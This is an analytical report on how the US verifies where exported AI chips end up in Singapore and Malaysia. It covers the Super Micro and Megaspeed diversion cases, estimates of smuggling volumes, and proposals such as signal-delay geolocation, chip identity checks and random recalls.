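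The policy puts pressure on a government by penalizing a company that may have done nothing wrong. BIS acknowledged in the 2022 rule that a company could pose a risk because of circumstances outside its control. The penalty gives the company a strong reason to lobby its government to let the inspectors in. But a government that doesn't care about the company can ignore the lobbying, and a company with something to hide may welcome the delay, because it could move every chip in the building over 120 days.

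Some evidence suggests that the pressure worked in China. BIS added 31 Chinese companies and institutions to its Unverified List on the day it adopted the policy. Two months later Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, described a "change in attitude" at China's commerce ministry, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China* (2022). Estevez was praising his own policy, but BIS also removed 27 parties from the list that December after verifying them, so inspectors were gaining access.

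BIS has not always followed up so firmly on checks it could not complete. In the Russia and Belarus audit, only 8 of 94 such checks led to an Unverified List entry. Many of the 94 may have failed for reasons other than a host government's refusal, so the audit is not a direct test of the 60-day policy. It does show that BIS needs staff to track open checks if it is to enforce its deadlines.

BIS is not publicly known to have used the policy because Singapore or Malaysia blocked a visit. When the US Commerce Department moved to put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List in November 2026, it cited the risk of diversion, and BIS had already made its visit 17 months earlier.

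The November 2026 rule adds penalties for countries that "tolerate evasion". The Bureau of Industry and Security may restrict imports, require more licenses, or downgrade a country's status in the export control system. It may also put foreign companies and individuals involved in evasion on the Entity List or temporarily bar exports to them. The bureau's summary of the rule gives no test for when a government has tolerated evasion. This vagueness may encourage governments to do more than the minimum, but it also makes it hard for Malaysian officials to know whether a permit system is enough or they must also find smugglers.

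### Why governments help or hold back

Both governments object to enforcing another country's law on their own territory. Singapore also has a practical reason to object. It trades with both the United States and China, and if it enforced American controls on request, it would find it harder to refuse a similar request from Beijing. It can prosecute smugglers for fraud without enforcing those controls.

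Teoh reports that data centers accounted for RM95.8 billion, or 43.9 percent, of the investment Malaysia approved in the first half of 2026, compared with RM1.25 billion in all of 2021. People in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity serves the Chinese market. Strict customer checks could therefore drive away a large part of the business, even though much of it was lawful before November 2026.

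The same investments are a reason to cooperate, since the data centers need American chips. Bankers told Teoh that lenders had paused about half of the financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centers while they waited for clarity from Washington. One said that no lender would lend to a company under US investigation. A credible inspection system may now be more useful to a data center developer than lax government oversight.

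Malaysia's trade minister told data center operators to comply with the new US AI chip restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the trade ministry planned to notify 117 approved data center projects once Washington had officially communicated the requirements. The ministry also asked the United States to clarify the licensing requirements and the rules on providing data center services to third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026).

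Singapore also wants to keep its supply of American technology. In mid-November, it and the United States agreed to follow up on arrangements for "continued trusted access" to it, according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026).

### Findings so far

Singapore's prosecutions are the most substantial published result in either country, but it is unclear whether they resulted from cooperation with Washington. The Ministry of Home Affairs says police and customs officers opened their investigation in February 2025 without a request from any country, and learned of US interest in Megaspeed only when BIS visited that June. US agencies had been investigating the company since 2024, according to a joint statement by the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026). If both accounts are right, the two governments investigated the same company separately for about four months.

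Cooperation after the visit was also poor, and Singapore puts much of the blame on the United States. Its police wanted records from Super Micro, which had supplied servers relevant to the investigation, but the company gave them limited help. The police raised the problem with US officials in July 2025 and asked the Justice Department and the FBI for help several times from September onward. The ministry said in November 2026 that it had still received little. The US agencies did not address this complaint in their joint statement four days later. American prosecutors may have wanted to protect their own criminal case, but they have not said so publicly.

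In February 2026 Singapore's police concluded that they had too little evidence to charge Megaspeed's former chief executive over the suspected false declarations. They gave her a warning for providing inaccurate information about her role and barred her from returning. It isn't known whether the missing records would have changed that result. Investigations of the company and six other people continue, but none of the six has been in Singapore since the case began.

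It is unclear whether or how Singapore asked Malaysia for information. Singapore says it sought information from the United States and "other destination jurisdictions", and the servers' first destination was Malaysia. Anwar said in November 2026 that Malaysia had received no formal request from Singapore or the United States. Both statements could be true if police asked informally. But an informal request would give Malaysian officials less reason to search their records, and Johari had cited the lack of a formal request as a reason not to investigate.

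Malaysia has fewer known enforcement results than Singapore. No prosecution, seizure or refused permit under its July 2025 directive is publicly known. The directive may still have deterred some smugglers or pushed them to use other countries, but nobody outside the government can tell without figures on permits and shipments. The review of past shipments could provide the first real evidence, especially if Customs compares the chips that entered Malaysia with those still in its data centers.

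On December 1 the State Department's Jacob Helberg said Washington was "very impressed" with Singapore's cooperation on the new export rules, according to CNA's *US says Singapore can shape standard for 'trusted AI data centres'* (2026). The rules were less than two weeks old and the inspection mechanism was still under discussion, so he was probably praising Singapore's willingness to help more than any inspection results.

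## How checks performed in the Megaspeed and Super Micro cases

Two cases make up about nine-tenths of the diverted or missing computing power in Epoch AI's list of allegations. In the first, US prosecutors accuse three people linked to the server maker Super Micro of sending AI servers to China through a Southeast Asian buyer. In the second, the cloud company Megaspeed appears to have imported tens of thousands more chips than anyone has found in its data centers. BIS conducted an end-use check in each case, and the suppliers conducted their own checks. The evidence is stronger in the Super Micro case, where one defendant has pleaded guilty. US prosecutors have announced no charges over Megaspeed.

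### The alleged Super Micro scheme

The indictment, made public on March 19, 2026, names Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of Super Micro, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* summarizes the allegations. Liaw and Chang told executives of a Southeast Asian firm, identified only as "Company-1", to order servers, supposedly for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States and delivered them through Taiwan. Company-1 then had a logistics firm repack the servers in unmarked boxes and send them to China.

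Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and prosecutors allege that "most" of them went to China. Epoch AI therefore puts the diverted amount between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion. The prosecutors' firmest figure is for late April to mid-May 2025, when they allege that at least $510 million worth went to China.

The AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect in mid-May 2025. That January, Liaw allegedly texted a Company-1 executive, "We need to speed these up before May 13!" (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers*). If the message is genuine, Liaw expected the rule to hinder the scheme, which is modest evidence that a license requirement would have done so.

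### What each check looked at

As Company-1's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance team put shipments on hold and started audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted, and Chang allegedly helped produce false leases to show that Company-1 had enough data center space. CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation* quotes prosecutors as saying that the defendants pressured compliance staff to approve shipments.

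The compliance team began an audit in late 2024, and Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor from inside the company to carry it out. The board was running a separate investigation around then, after the accounting firm EY resigned as Super Micro's auditor. Gerut (2026) reports in *Supermicro’s co-founder allegedly smuggled $2.5 billion in Nvidia-chipped servers to China* that the board's investigators reviewed 11 export transactions EY had noted and found no sign that anyone had tried to get around the controls. It isn't clear whether any of the 11 involved Company-1.

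The company planned a more rigorous audit for August 2025. Sun and Chang allegedly filled Company-1's warehouses with replicas, which Sun expected to take about 100 people. According to KEYT, the auditor was elsewhere, being entertained at Company-1's expense, and Sun sent photos and videos of the staged servers. Sun told Liaw that the audit had gone smoothly and covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. Liaw placed new orders within days.

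In December 2025, BIS sent an officer to conduct a post-shipment verification. Sun and another broker allegedly prepared some of the same replicas, with matching labels and serial numbers. Sun then answered the officer's questions under a false name, claiming to work for Company-1's law firm.

| Check | What it covered | Why it was not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Holds by Super Micro's compliance team | Whether Company-1 was the real user and had room for the servers | Managers allegedly worked to lift the holds and supplied false leases |
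| Company audit, late 2024 | Company-1's purchases | A manager under suspicion now allegedly arranged who would do it |
| Board investigation, 2024 | Whether 11 shipments were lawful when they left | A buyer can divert a lawful shipment later |
| Company audit, August 2025 | Whether 2,107 units were in three warehouses | The auditor was off site and received pictures of replicas |
| BIS post-shipment verification, December 2025 | Servers in storage and answers from people on site | The servers were replicas, and an alleged conspirator gave the answers |

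The two later checks tested whether the right boxes were in a warehouse. Company-1 would have found it harder to show that it could use what it had bought. Epoch AI estimates that $2.5 billion paid for about 80,000 chips, enough to fill 10,000 eight-chip servers. At roughly 10 kilowatts each, those servers would need about 100 megawatts before cooling, or around 7 percent of Malaysia's data center capacity. A facility that large is hard to fake, and a call to the landlord or the power company named in the leases might have shown whether it existed.

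Storage alone was suspicious, because a company that leaves a $250,000 server in a box loses money every month as newer chips reduce its value. The replicas could not run programs, so the deception worked only while nobody expected the servers to be in use. BIS already considered a lack of power or cooling a red flag.

Even if every server had been real, the August audit would not have cleared Company-1. If each of the 2,107 units was an eight-chip server, the audit accounted for about a fifth of the 10,000 servers. Some of the rest came from later orders, but an auditor with the complete sales list could have asked where the servers from earlier orders were.

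### Did the BIS officer notice?

BIS has not published the rating it gave the December visit. The Justice Department describes the replicas as part of an "attempt" to pass the inspection, which leaves open whether the officer believed Sun. Super Micro's chief executive, Charles Liang, went further in a letter to stakeholders, saying the schemes had deceived both federal authorities and the company's compliance team (Supermicro 2026). Super Micro benefits from that account, because the company looks less careless if the fraud also fooled the government.

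The officer may have been suspicious before the visit. Epoch AI mentions that BIS had put a hold on Super Micro's shipments to Company-1 long before the indictment, but gives no date. Prosecutors obtained the indictment about three months after the visit, and it quotes private messages from January 2025 onward. Investigators had probably started before the visit, because three months is a short time to build the whole case.

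Prosecutors have not publicly explained what first led them to Company-1. The earliest warning in the public record came from Super Micro's compliance staff, but it isn't clear whether they contacted the government. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun preparing the replicas, and the footage is strong evidence of a cover-up. But investigators could have obtained it after the visit, so it doesn't establish that the cameras exposed the scheme.

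A visit can help a prosecution even when the inspector sees nothing wrong, because a smuggler must either admit that the goods are gone or lie to a federal officer. Sun allegedly lied, and the replicas and the false name would be much harder to explain to a jury than a missing invoice.

### Where the Super Micro case stands

Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods from the United States, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The plea establishes that Sun took part in a criminal scheme, but it does not prove every detail of the indictment or prove the case against Liaw, who has pleaded not guilty.

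Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reports that Sun is due to be sentenced in September 2027 and that Chang has not appeared in court. Liaw's trial has reportedly moved from November 2026 to March 2027. Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, attributes the delay to a grand jury subpoena to Super Micro that may matter to Liaw's defense. A trial could reveal how investigators found the scheme and what the BIS officer concluded.

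Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself. The company said in August that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme. That month Taiwan indicted nine people on charges of helping to forge documents to cover up illegal server exports. According to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026), they include a senior manager at Nvidia and two Super Micro employees. If the charges are true, some employees of the companies that were supposed to screen buyers helped those buyers pass the screening.

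### Megaspeed: two counts that do not match

Megaspeed and Company-1 appear to be different companies. Epoch AI notes that Megaspeed reportedly bought from Nvidia directly and from another server maker, Aivres. Unlike in the Company-1 case, nobody has publicly described replicas or forged leases at Megaspeed. The suspicion rests largely on comparing two numbers that Bloomberg published in December 2025 and Epoch AI quotes.

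Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia had catalogued Megaspeed-owned servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 chips across the company's sites. The difference is about 50,000 chips, or 37 percent of the imports.

Nvidia has said that its visits found no diversion. That statement and Bloomberg's figures could both be true if Nvidia's staff found every server they looked for at the sites they visited, while other servers were elsewhere. A list of deliveries would have made the gap easy to find. If 37 percent of the listed chips were absent, checking about seven at random would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing.

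The missing chips were not necessarily smuggled, however. Some of the 50,000 could have been in storage, on their way to a data center or at a site that Nvidia had not visited. Nvidia may have counted before the last shipments arrived. Its catalog covered servers that Megaspeed owned, so it might have left out machines held in the name of an affiliate such as Speedmatrix. Megaspeed could also have sold some chips to a lawful buyer. Still, 50,000 is a large number of chips to lose track of. These explanations are easy to check against invoices and serial numbers, but no such check is public.

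Nvidia knows its own products and can get into a customer's building more easily than BIS can, but it also has a financial interest in what its inspections find. Megaspeed was a very large customer, and a bad finding would have cost Nvidia sales and raised questions about its earlier ones. Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions includes the Chinese appliance company's order, even though Nvidia inspected it. After Super Micro's executives were charged, an Nvidia spokesperson told CRN that enforcement was "rigorous and effective". By July 2026, Nvidia was reportedly tightening its own checks on servers (Chen, 2026, *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further*).

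### The government's Megaspeed inquiry

The Departments of Commerce and Justice gave their account in November 2026. They said Commerce noticed suspicious activity through "proactive monitoring" for diverted chips and opened an inquiry in 2024. In May 2025, Commerce asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officers carried out their joint end-use check.

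BIS was right to ask for the sales records first, since they could have given its agents a list to check against. But the two departments mention only an interview with the chief executive, and have not said whether Nvidia supplied complete records before the visit or whether anyone counted servers during it. The visit presumably took place in Singapore, since Singapore's police took part, but the data centers in question are in Malaysia. Interviewing the chief executive and reviewing the company's files could help test Megaspeed's account, but agents would have had to inspect the data centers to confirm that the 50,000 chips were there.

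What happened next is disputed. The departments write that Justice "took the lead role" in the criminal investigation after the June check. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes a New York Times report of a less orderly handover. In August 2025 Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, wrote to the BIS agents by email that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had permitted the company to contact them about the case. The agents declined to meet and forwarded the emails to Kessler. A Commerce official told the newspaper that Kessler replied that they should handle the case strictly by the book.

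Some officials nevertheless thought the contact broke procedure and could taint the investigation. Justice then asked Commerce to pause its work, according to the Times, and took over the case.

Both accounts say that the Justice Department took over after the site visit, but they differ on what prompted the change. The departments said they wanted to correct inaccurate reporting, but they did not identify the errors or mention Teter's email. The Times's account doesn't prove that Nvidia caused the transfer, let alone wanted it. Justice normally leads criminal cases, and it may have stepped in to protect this one from the appearance of interference. The pause could still have hurt verification if it stopped BIS from following up on the visit promptly. Neither account mentions a second visit.

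As of early December 2026, no US charges against Megaspeed or its executives are public. Commerce has moved to restrict sales to the company, and Singapore is still investigating it. Almost 18 months after the site visit, it remains unclear whether Megaspeed diverted any chips.

### What raised the first alarm

In both cases, the first known alarm came before the site visit. Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold well before the BIS visit of December 2025. Commerce had been investigating Megaspeed for months, possibly more than a year, before its agents arrived. The phrase "proactive monitoring" could mean searches of shipping records, intelligence reports, or both, so it doesn't establish that trade data exposed Megaspeed. But Bloomberg's import total shows how much a reporter could learn from such data once Megaspeed had attracted attention.

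The smaller cases are more mixed. ALX Solutions, the California exporter, failed an end-use check in Singapore. The visit produced evidence against the company, but prosecutors have not said whether anyone suspected it beforehand. Singapore's police opened their case against Aperia's executives without a request from another government.

On November 30, 2026, a spokesperson for the server maker Gigabyte said that a server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai had been shipped to Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai* (2026). Finding a server in China is better evidence of diversion than finding it missing from where it was supposed to be. If the maker can match the server to a sale, investigators know which buyer to question, though they still have to find out who moved it.

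C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that traces illicit networks through public records, looked for both shipments and purchases of restricted chips. In Southeast Asian trade data, it found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. In Chinese government records, it found at least 56 restricted chips that universities and research institutes had bought for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. The suppliers had often bundled these chips into much larger contracts.

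The 50 shipments average $268,000 each, about the price of one eight-chip server. Their total value is roughly 0.5% of Company-1's purchases. C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents, and it acknowledges that its figures almost certainly understate the trade. A smuggler who ships servers in unmarked boxes is unlikely to name the chips on a customs form. Trade data is therefore good for finding careless smugglers and can reveal a buyer whose imports are far too large for its business, but it is a poor measure of the total trade.

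The chips had usually left by the time charges were filed. Prosecutors say the Super Micro scheme began around October 2023, about 29 months before the indictment. The $510 million worth of servers left within a few weeks. Epoch AI points out that detection is easier than interception, because one arrest can uncover years of earlier shipments. Authorities could therefore detect a large share of smuggled chips while stopping very few at the border.

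### How Epoch AI estimates what nobody caught

Epoch AI approached the total from two directions. On the diversion side, it started with alleged cases from 2024 and 2025 and discounted them for claims that might be false or exaggerated. It treated reports as about 80 percent accurate overall, with a 90 percent range of 61 to 94 percent, and made further adjustments for individual cases. It then divided by the share of smuggling that it assumed had come to light:

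Total smuggled = known diversion after discounts ÷ detection rate

Suppose, for illustration, that 150,000 H100-equivalents remain after the discounts. If investigators and journalists detect 80 percent of smuggling, the total is about 188,000. At 25 percent it is 600,000, and at 10 percent it is 1.5 million. The total depends more on the detection rate, the number with the least evidence behind it, than on any single allegation.

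Epoch AI used a median detection rate of about 25 percent, drawing on studies that suggest authorities detect about 25 percent of tax evasion and 33 percent of corporate fraud. These are reasonable starting points, but nobody has shown that chip smuggling resembles either offense. Smuggling may be harder to detect because BIS had no license file for most buyers in Southeast Asia, whereas a tax office receives a return from almost everyone it polices. However, AI servers are large and expensive, and only a few companies make them, which may make them easier to trace. Epoch AI gives its 90 percent range as 10 to 80 percent in the main text and 10 to 60 percent in a note.

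The resale estimate avoids this assumption by multiplying the number of sellers in the Chinese market by the number of chips each one sells in a year. For 2024, Epoch AI used a range of 38 to 150 sellers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. Because some buyers arrange their own smuggling, it then raised the result on the assumption that sellers handle about 82 percent of the chips.

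| Estimate | What it counts | Central figure | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for a New American Security | Chips smuggled in 2024 | 140,000 | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | H100-equivalents through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, diversion side | H100-equivalents through 2025 | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, resale side | H100-equivalents through 2025 | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
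| Epoch AI, combined | H100-equivalents through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The agreement among these figures is weaker evidence than it seems because the estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology policy, based its estimate on one in a study by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Epoch AI took much of its resale model from the same study. If that study misjudged how much a typical seller handles, all three estimates could be wrong in the same direction.

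The resale estimate offers a rough test of the assumed detection rate. If the 150,000 H100-equivalents of known diversion are real and the total is 700,000, about 21 percent has been detected. The share would be 65 percent at the low end of the resale range and less than 7 percent at the high end. The resale estimate is therefore consistent with Epoch AI's assumption, but also with a rate three times as high or a third as high.

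In both calculations, "detected" means anyone found out, including a reporter who interviewed a smuggler in Shenzhen. Neither measures how often BIS officers discover the fraud when they visit a dishonest buyer.

### Why the known cases cannot give a miss rate

An inspection's miss rate is the share of visited sites with diverted chips where the inspector fails to notice the diversion. Calculating it requires a count of every such site that BIS visited, but the public record includes only those where the diversion came to light.

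Suppose BIS visits 100 sites and 20 of them have diverted chips. Its officers catch 8 and miss 12, so the true miss rate is 60 percent. Tips later expose 3 of the 12. If BIS publishes everything it knows, the public learns of 11 such sites, including 3 that the officers missed, so the miss rate appears to be 27 percent.

The public figure could just as easily be too high. BIS may keep its successful checks confidential while it investigates, and a smuggler who abandons a plan after a visit leaves no diversion to report. If only one of the 8 catches became public, the same 3 misses would give an apparent miss rate of 75 percent. Epoch AI's list also leaves out attempts that are known to have failed, so it can't show how often the controls worked.

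The Super Micro case shows that a determined buyer can prepare a convincing fake inventory for an inspector, but not how many buyers do so. Staging thousands of replicas took money, warehouse space and many workers, and most resellers could not manage it. But a small reseller may not need a fake inventory, since BIS may never visit.

One possible way around the problem is to estimate the total from the overlap between two lists. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second. If prosecutors know of 20 smuggling operations, journalists know of 15, and 5 appear on both lists, the same method gives a total of 20 × 15 ÷ 5 = 60. But the method works only if the two lists are independent. Journalists read indictments and investigators read newspapers, so the lists overlap more than they would by chance. If the overlap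 were 10 instead of 5, the estimate would fall to 30, even though the number of operations had not changed. Epoch AI's diversion and resale lists are not independent either. They share five cases because the same evidence covered both ends of the trade.

The number of prosecutions is also weak evidence of how well checks work, because more charges could mean better detection, more smuggling, or both. Commerce and Justice cite 17 defendants in six chip smuggling investigations under the current administration as an "extremely strong track record". Prosecutors have continued to bring cases, including one in early October 2026 against a California man accused of sending $300 million of AI servers to China.

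Without a miss rate, it is hard to know how much a favorable rating is worth. Suppose one buyer in ten is diverting chips and honest buyers always pass. If *m* is the miss rate, the chance that a buyer who passed is dishonest is:

0.1*m* ÷ (0.1*m* + 0.9)

If inspectors miss one dishonest buyer in ten, a pass lowers the estimated chance of diversion from 10 percent to about 1 percent. If they miss nine in ten, it lowers the chance only to about 9 percent. The public evidence does not rule out either miss rate. To narrow the range, BIS would have to inspect some randomly chosen buyers thoroughly enough to be confident whether diversion had occurred, then compare the results with what an ordinary visit would have found.

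Even less is known about rented chips. Epoch AI's estimate covers only hardware physically moved into China, and C4ADS counted shipments and purchases, so neither includes chips that a data center rents to a barred user.

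## Proposals for stronger verification, 2025–2026

BIS lacks the money and staff to visit every data center often, and a smuggler who expects a visit can prepare by staging equipment. Most recent proposals would therefore check on chips between visits or make inspectors harder to fool. Avellar and Grunewald surveyed methods that they believe the United States could introduce within about a year. They assumed that BIS's shortages would continue, so they favored methods that exporters, operators or outside auditors could carry out.

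They rated each method's effectiveness using their own judgment rather than tests. "High" means that a method is difficult to evade for every kind of adversary they considered, from small brokers to state-backed companies. "Medium" means that a sophisticated adversary could get around it, and "low" that a moderately resourced one could defeat it alone. They rated physical inspections high even though they describe the replica servers in the Super Micro case, so they seem to assume that inspectors do their work well.

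| Method | Effectiveness, as Avellar and Grunewald judge it | Access needed | A main weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal delay | High | Not invasive | Chips that are switched off do not answer |
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive | Each visit is expensive, and an operator can stage equipment |
| Recall of randomly chosen chips | High | Relatively invasive | Staff must recognize substitutes |
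| Fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, but only during setup | An operator could replace the live picture with a fake one |
| Live video walkthrough | Medium | Relatively invasive | The operator's staff hold the camera |
| Audit of customer screening | Medium | Not invasive | An exporter may leave a customer out |
| Tracing export documents | Low | Not invasive | Smugglers can forge documents |

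### Locating a chip by signal delay

Advanced AI chips contain a secret cryptographic key with which they can prove their identity. To find out roughly where a chip is, a computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with its key and returns the result. The landmark server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took. Because no signal can travel faster than light, the time puts a ceiling on the distance:

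Maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a landmark server near Singapore gets a reply after 2 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 1 millisecond traveling each way, so the chip is within 200 kilometers. Hainan, China's southernmost province, is almost 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, and a reply from there would take nearly 20 milliseconds. A radio link can be about 50 percent faster than fiber, so a cautious verifier would allow for 300 kilometers instead of 200, which still rules out southern China.

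A 10-millisecond limit would be strict enough to exclude China. Even if the messages traveled as fast as a radio signal, a reply within that time would place the chip within 1,500 kilometers of Singapore. The limit would also allow for a chip in Kuala Lumpur, about 310 kilometers from Singapore, which can't reply within 2 milliseconds and might take 7 or 8 because of the cables and switches along the way.

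A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is not in China, but a slow one proves little because the network may have been busy or the signal may have taken a roundabout route. The verifier would have to try again or use a landmark server closer to the data center. Servers also need to be closer together near the Chinese border. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometers from China, so a verifier using a server in Singapore could not tell which side of the border a chip in Hanoi was on.

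Even with good coverage, the method gives only a rough position. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a Washington research center, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. Johor Bahru is less than 20 miles from Singapore. The method could show that a chip had not gone to China, but not that it was still in the building named on its license.

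The cost is low relative to the price of the chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite an estimate of less than $1 million to develop the chip software and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year to run the landmark servers. Spread over a million chips, the highest running cost is $12.50 per chip each year, while a chip in a $300,000 eight-chip server costs about $37,500.

A chip responds only when it is installed, switched on and connected to a network, so the method can't track chips in a warehouse or on a ship. It would not have located Company-1's servers if they went to China without running in Southeast Asia. But a prolonged lack of response from thousands of new servers would have been a good reason to ask where they were.

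An adversary might also try to falsify the measurement. A private network can be faster than the public internet but not faster than light, so the verifier should base the limit on the speed of light rather than on typical internet delays. Taking control of a landmark server or extracting a chip's key is more dangerous. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call key extraction the main security problem, because whoever has the key can make the chip appear to be somewhere else. They were considering treaties between rival states, so they assumed an adversary with a government's resources. A reseller in Johor would probably find extraction much harder, but a single company that learned how to do it could sell the service to others.

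### Nvidia's location software

Researchers have already built a rudimentary prototype for the H100, according to Avellar and Grunewald. Nvidia announced its own product, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. Customers could choose to install the software to monitor their chips across several data centers, and the information it collects could indicate which country a chip is in. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) notes that Nvidia would not say at the time whether the software could prevent smuggling.

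On November 30, 2026, Nvidia made its Fleet Intelligence software compulsory for non-U.S. "neoclouds," newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. The software is free, and Nvidia now says it will help against smuggling and diversion (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). It combines data that servers send about themselves with measurements of signal delay (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). Cloud companies in Southeast Asia reportedly also have to join the monitoring program to become official Nvidia partners (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*).

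Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, fewer than the 136,000 or more that Megaspeed alone reportedly imported. Nvidia has given no start date for the new requirement. 凤凰网's *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that Nvidia also hasn't said whether operators must install the software on chips they already have. It adds that the software can't shut chips down remotely and that Nvidia will continue to visit customers.

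If the requirement covers existing chips, it could help settle the Megaspeed case. Nvidia would learn how many of the 136,000 chips are running and roughly where, regardless of who owns the building. But Nvidia would hold evidence that could embarrass it, as it did after its visits to Megaspeed. BIS could rely more on the results if it received them directly or could query the chips itself.

Nvidia's requirement is also only a commercial term. It does not apply to an operator that buys used servers from someone else, and Nvidia could drop it if a competitor won customers with looser requirements.

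### Proving a chip's identity during a visit

Because an operator can copy labels, Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers only for a first screening and then using a powered-on chip's built-in key to verify its identity. The officer picks a serial number from the exporter's list, finds that chip and sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with its key, and the officer compares the signature with the manufacturer's record for that serial number.

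A replica like the ones allegedly shown to the BIS officer in December 2025 could not respond to an identity check. An older chip with a copied label could respond, but its response would show that it was the wrong chip. At a site where 5 percent of the chips are missing, an officer with a reliable identity check would need to test 59 chips, compared with 299 if officers recognize only one substitute in five. Testing 59 chips at five minutes each would take about five hours.

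The officer has to use equipment that the operator doesn't control. The officer must make sure that the answer comes from the chip in the room and not from one elsewhere on the network, perhaps by disconnecting the server from outside lines during the test. Boxed chips need power and a working server before anyone can test them. Since an operator might find it unreasonable to set up a whole warehouse of boxed servers, the officer could ask for a few chosen at random.

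Avellar and Grunewald also recommend simpler precautions that require no new technology. The company should submit the names and credentials of its representatives beforehand so that nobody can answer inspectors' questions under a false name, as Sun allegedly did. Inspectors should look for tampered labels and test whether the equipment works. They should also upload photographs marked with the time and place to a BIS database, which would help address the Inspector General's finding that evidence was missing from BIS's files.

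### A chip registry and random recalls

Avellar and Grunewald propose a central BIS registry with the serial number and owner of each controlled chip, which would give inspectors a list of the chips that should be at each site. Companies would report when they sold or moved a chip. BIS could then compare the exporter's records with the operator's, find two companies claiming the same chip, or notice a small firm that had acquired thousands of chips.

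BIS could easily collect serial numbers from Nvidia and the large server makers. Tracking resales abroad would be much harder, because BIS would depend on reports from small foreign companies and help from their governments. A smuggler could leave a chip registered to its last honest owner, and BIS would discover this only if it sometimes asked owners to produce the chips registered to them.

Under one proposal, BIS would recall randomly selected chips for inspection. It would choose serial numbers and tell the owners to send those chips within 24 to 48 hours to a nearby US embassy, consulate or Commercial Service office. The owners would use an established courier, such as FedEx or DHL, to reduce the risk that someone sends a chip from another country. Staff would check each chip's identity and return it. If a chip arrived late, showed signs of tampering or never came, BIS would investigate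 or send an inspector.

Meeting the deadline alone doesn't prove that a chip was in the country, because an airplane can carry one from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur in a few hours. But a smuggler who had already sold the chip would have to persuade the new owner to take it out of a working server and then get it through two customs services, and BIS could ask for another chip the next week. BIS can also use a recall to check chips in storage, which it cannot do with signal delay.

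Avellar and Grunewald expect little disruption, because data centers already replace chips that fail. They cite a study of 1,056 chips at a US supercomputing center, where technicians replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. At that rate, a data center with 10,000 chips would replace 45 a year, and a BIS recall of a 59-chip sample in the same year would more than double the number removed. For a company with 100,000 chips, the same recall would increase removals by only about 13 percent.

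Recalls may also be less convenient for newer hardware. Nvidia's GB300 racks hold four chips in each liquid-cooled tray, so an operator might have to send a whole tray. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS lend replacements from a reserve stock, which it would have to buy and store. The embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognize substitutes. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend starting in a few places where the risk of diversion is high, such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

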